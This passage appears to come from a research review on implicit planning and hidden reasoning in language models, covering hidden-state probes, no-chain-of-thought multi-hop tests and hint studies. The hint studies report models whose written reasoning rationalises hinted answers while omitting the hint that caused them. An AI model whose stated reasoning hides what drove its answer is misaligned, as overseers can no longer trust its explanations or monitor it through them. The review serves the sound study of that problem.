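Here $P(s)$ is the model's prior, the probability it assigns to that response for this kind of task in general. $P(I\mid s)$ measures how well the response accounts for the particular prompt. When the prompt is unclear to the model, many responses account for it about equally well, so the prior has more influence and the model starts with its usual response for that kind of task. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more familiar and the response moves towards what the prompt asked for. A plan decoded early would then predict later words poorly because the model had since changed it.

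In one experiment, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters guessed the heights of 60 random people in the UK. Each model produced 69 sequences, each with a different starting height. The researchers fitted a regression to predict later guesses from hidden states. Its predictions were much less accurate for tokens further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on. The researchers interpret this improvement, which is the rise described earlier, as growing adherence to a plan.

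The sequences may have become more regular, especially since the models always chose the most probable token. Each regression had only 69 sequences to fit, while every hidden state contained thousands of values. The paper reports how well the regressions fitted the data but doesn't describe a test on separate sequences, so overfitting may have inflated the scores. A useful control would predict the later guesses from the visible numbers alone.

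The other experiment compared the models' outputs with a known mean. The models received 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose true mean ranged from −50 to 50, and had to generate 64 more. They then received only their own 64 numbers and continued again. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the genuine sample and 9.4 after its own. After a biased start, the outputs usually settled near the true mean.

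Llama's results fit the proposed account in some conditions, but when the true mean was 30 or −30, its first number was further from the mean after its own sample than after the other kind of context. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two kinds of context was statistically significant.

A model could produce this pattern of bias and recovery without a plan, by choosing each number separately and relying on habit at first and on the recent numbers later. Independent random numbers are also an odd test of planning, because a good answer needs no connection between the current number and later ones. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether free text shows the same patterns.

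### Answers with no written steps

Preventing a model from writing any intermediate steps gives a cleaner test of hidden reasoning. For one question in a Redwood Research test, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. It has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it answers immediately, any intermediate step must have happened in its hidden states.

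A model that answers a multi-step question correctly may still have used a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might reach the correct answer, the United States, by associating it with her name, without using the year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

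*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) has stronger controls. It trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so they couldn't have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other real. If the researchers had tested only pairs of invented facts, they might have concluded that the models couldn't combine facts internally at all.

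Newer models are generally better at combining facts they already know, but not every release improves. Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that required combining two such facts and 34% of those that required three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5.

Redwood Research has also estimated time horizons for models that answer immediately. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a doubling time of about a year, roughly twice the 182 days found in an earlier study of agents that could reason in writing. The paper attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The tasks include some factual recall, so the trend is an imperfect measure of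 hidden reasoning. In an earlier test on mathematics problems, Redwood Research also had to rely on Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long people would take.

These results are evidence of hidden reasoning, but not necessarily of planning. In the Tesla question, 86 is a step towards the answer, not a later word the model is preparing to write. The model also has to give its whole answer immediately, so there are no words in between that a plan could affect.

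### When written reasoning omits the cause of an answer

Studies of biased prompts test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. In the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues mentioned earlier, models often rationalised wrong answers that their prompts suggested. Chen and colleagues reported similar behaviour in newer reasoning models in 2025. Maar and colleagues interpret both results as implicit planning. On their reading, the model must have had the suggested answer before it wrote the explanation, and then chosen steps that led to it.

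Biased-prompt studies show that the prompt affected the answer and that the explanation left this out, but not when the model settled on the answer. The model may have chosen it in advance, but it can also read the prompt again at every token. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, the model could use that remark as it writes each sentence and gradually move towards B without having chosen it beforehand. The same doubt applies to experiments that change the last word of a couplet's first line.

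In a more recent study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of added hint, such as a user's opinion or information about how the answer would be graded. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

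For comparison, Young cites earlier acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises Chen and colleagues' findings as 1 to 20%. The figures probably differ because some are averages over all kinds of hint and others are reported separately for each kind. Rates also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). They are therefore hard to compare across studies.

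A model can leave out a hint and still depend on the steps it does write, so researchers have to change those steps to test for that dependence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 study in which corrupting individual steps stopped affecting the answer after about 70 to 85% of the chain. This is consistent with the model having settled on its answer by then, but it also suggests that the earlier text mattered. The paper also describes another study, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

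The faithfulness of written reasoning probably also depends on how much the model needs it to solve the problem. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it is less able to skip the written steps on a path problem too long for it to trace internally. Even then, those steps could omit why the model chose its goal.

### Changing the goal and little else

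The most informative behavioural tests keep the local context the same and change only the goal. In Frydenlund's small graph, one arm from node 4 goes through 8 to 7, another through 9 to 3, and a third through 5 to 6. If the goal is 7, the first step should be 8, and if the goal is 3, it should be 9. A researcher can give the model the same links in the same shuffled order with each goal and require an immediate answer. A model that ignored the goal and chose among the three arms at random would get both versions right one time in nine.

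Success on many such pairs is hard to explain without look-ahead. The node numbers are arbitrary, so word associations don't help. Shuffling the links prevents the model from copying a node at a fixed distance from the goal. Because the model can't write any steps, it has to trace the connection internally. Researchers can lengthen the arms to find out how far the tracing extends.

The accountant sentence is a weaker test of this kind. Changing "financial records" to "legal cases" might change "an" to "a", because the next word could now be "lawyer". The article follows "is" in both sentences, but the crude association between subject and article mentioned earlier could also produce the change. An invented profession would help rule out that association, if the model had learned its name and duties in separate texts and had never seen the duties next to the article.

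Success at the first step doesn't show that the model keeps a plan for the remaining ones. To test that, researchers can replace the first step with a wrong one and let the model continue, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did with models that had learned the path-star shortcut. Those models followed the wrong arm. A model that kept track of its goal might stop or turn back if the rules allowed it, but it could also do that by rereading the goal.

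Maar and colleagues' test of removing the first line of a couplet is also behavioural when they use it without steering. It can show that the second line leads towards a certain rhyme, but not whether the model chose the rhyming word in advance or kept using the first line as it wrote the second.

More behavioural data can't always show whether a model has stored a plan or is working without one. In principle, two networks could give every next token the same probability after every possible text, even though one stores a chosen rhyme and the other works out what suits the prompt afresh at each word. They would get the same score on any test of their outputs. Only an experiment on their hidden states could tell them apart, such as changing the stored rhyme in the first network without changing the text.
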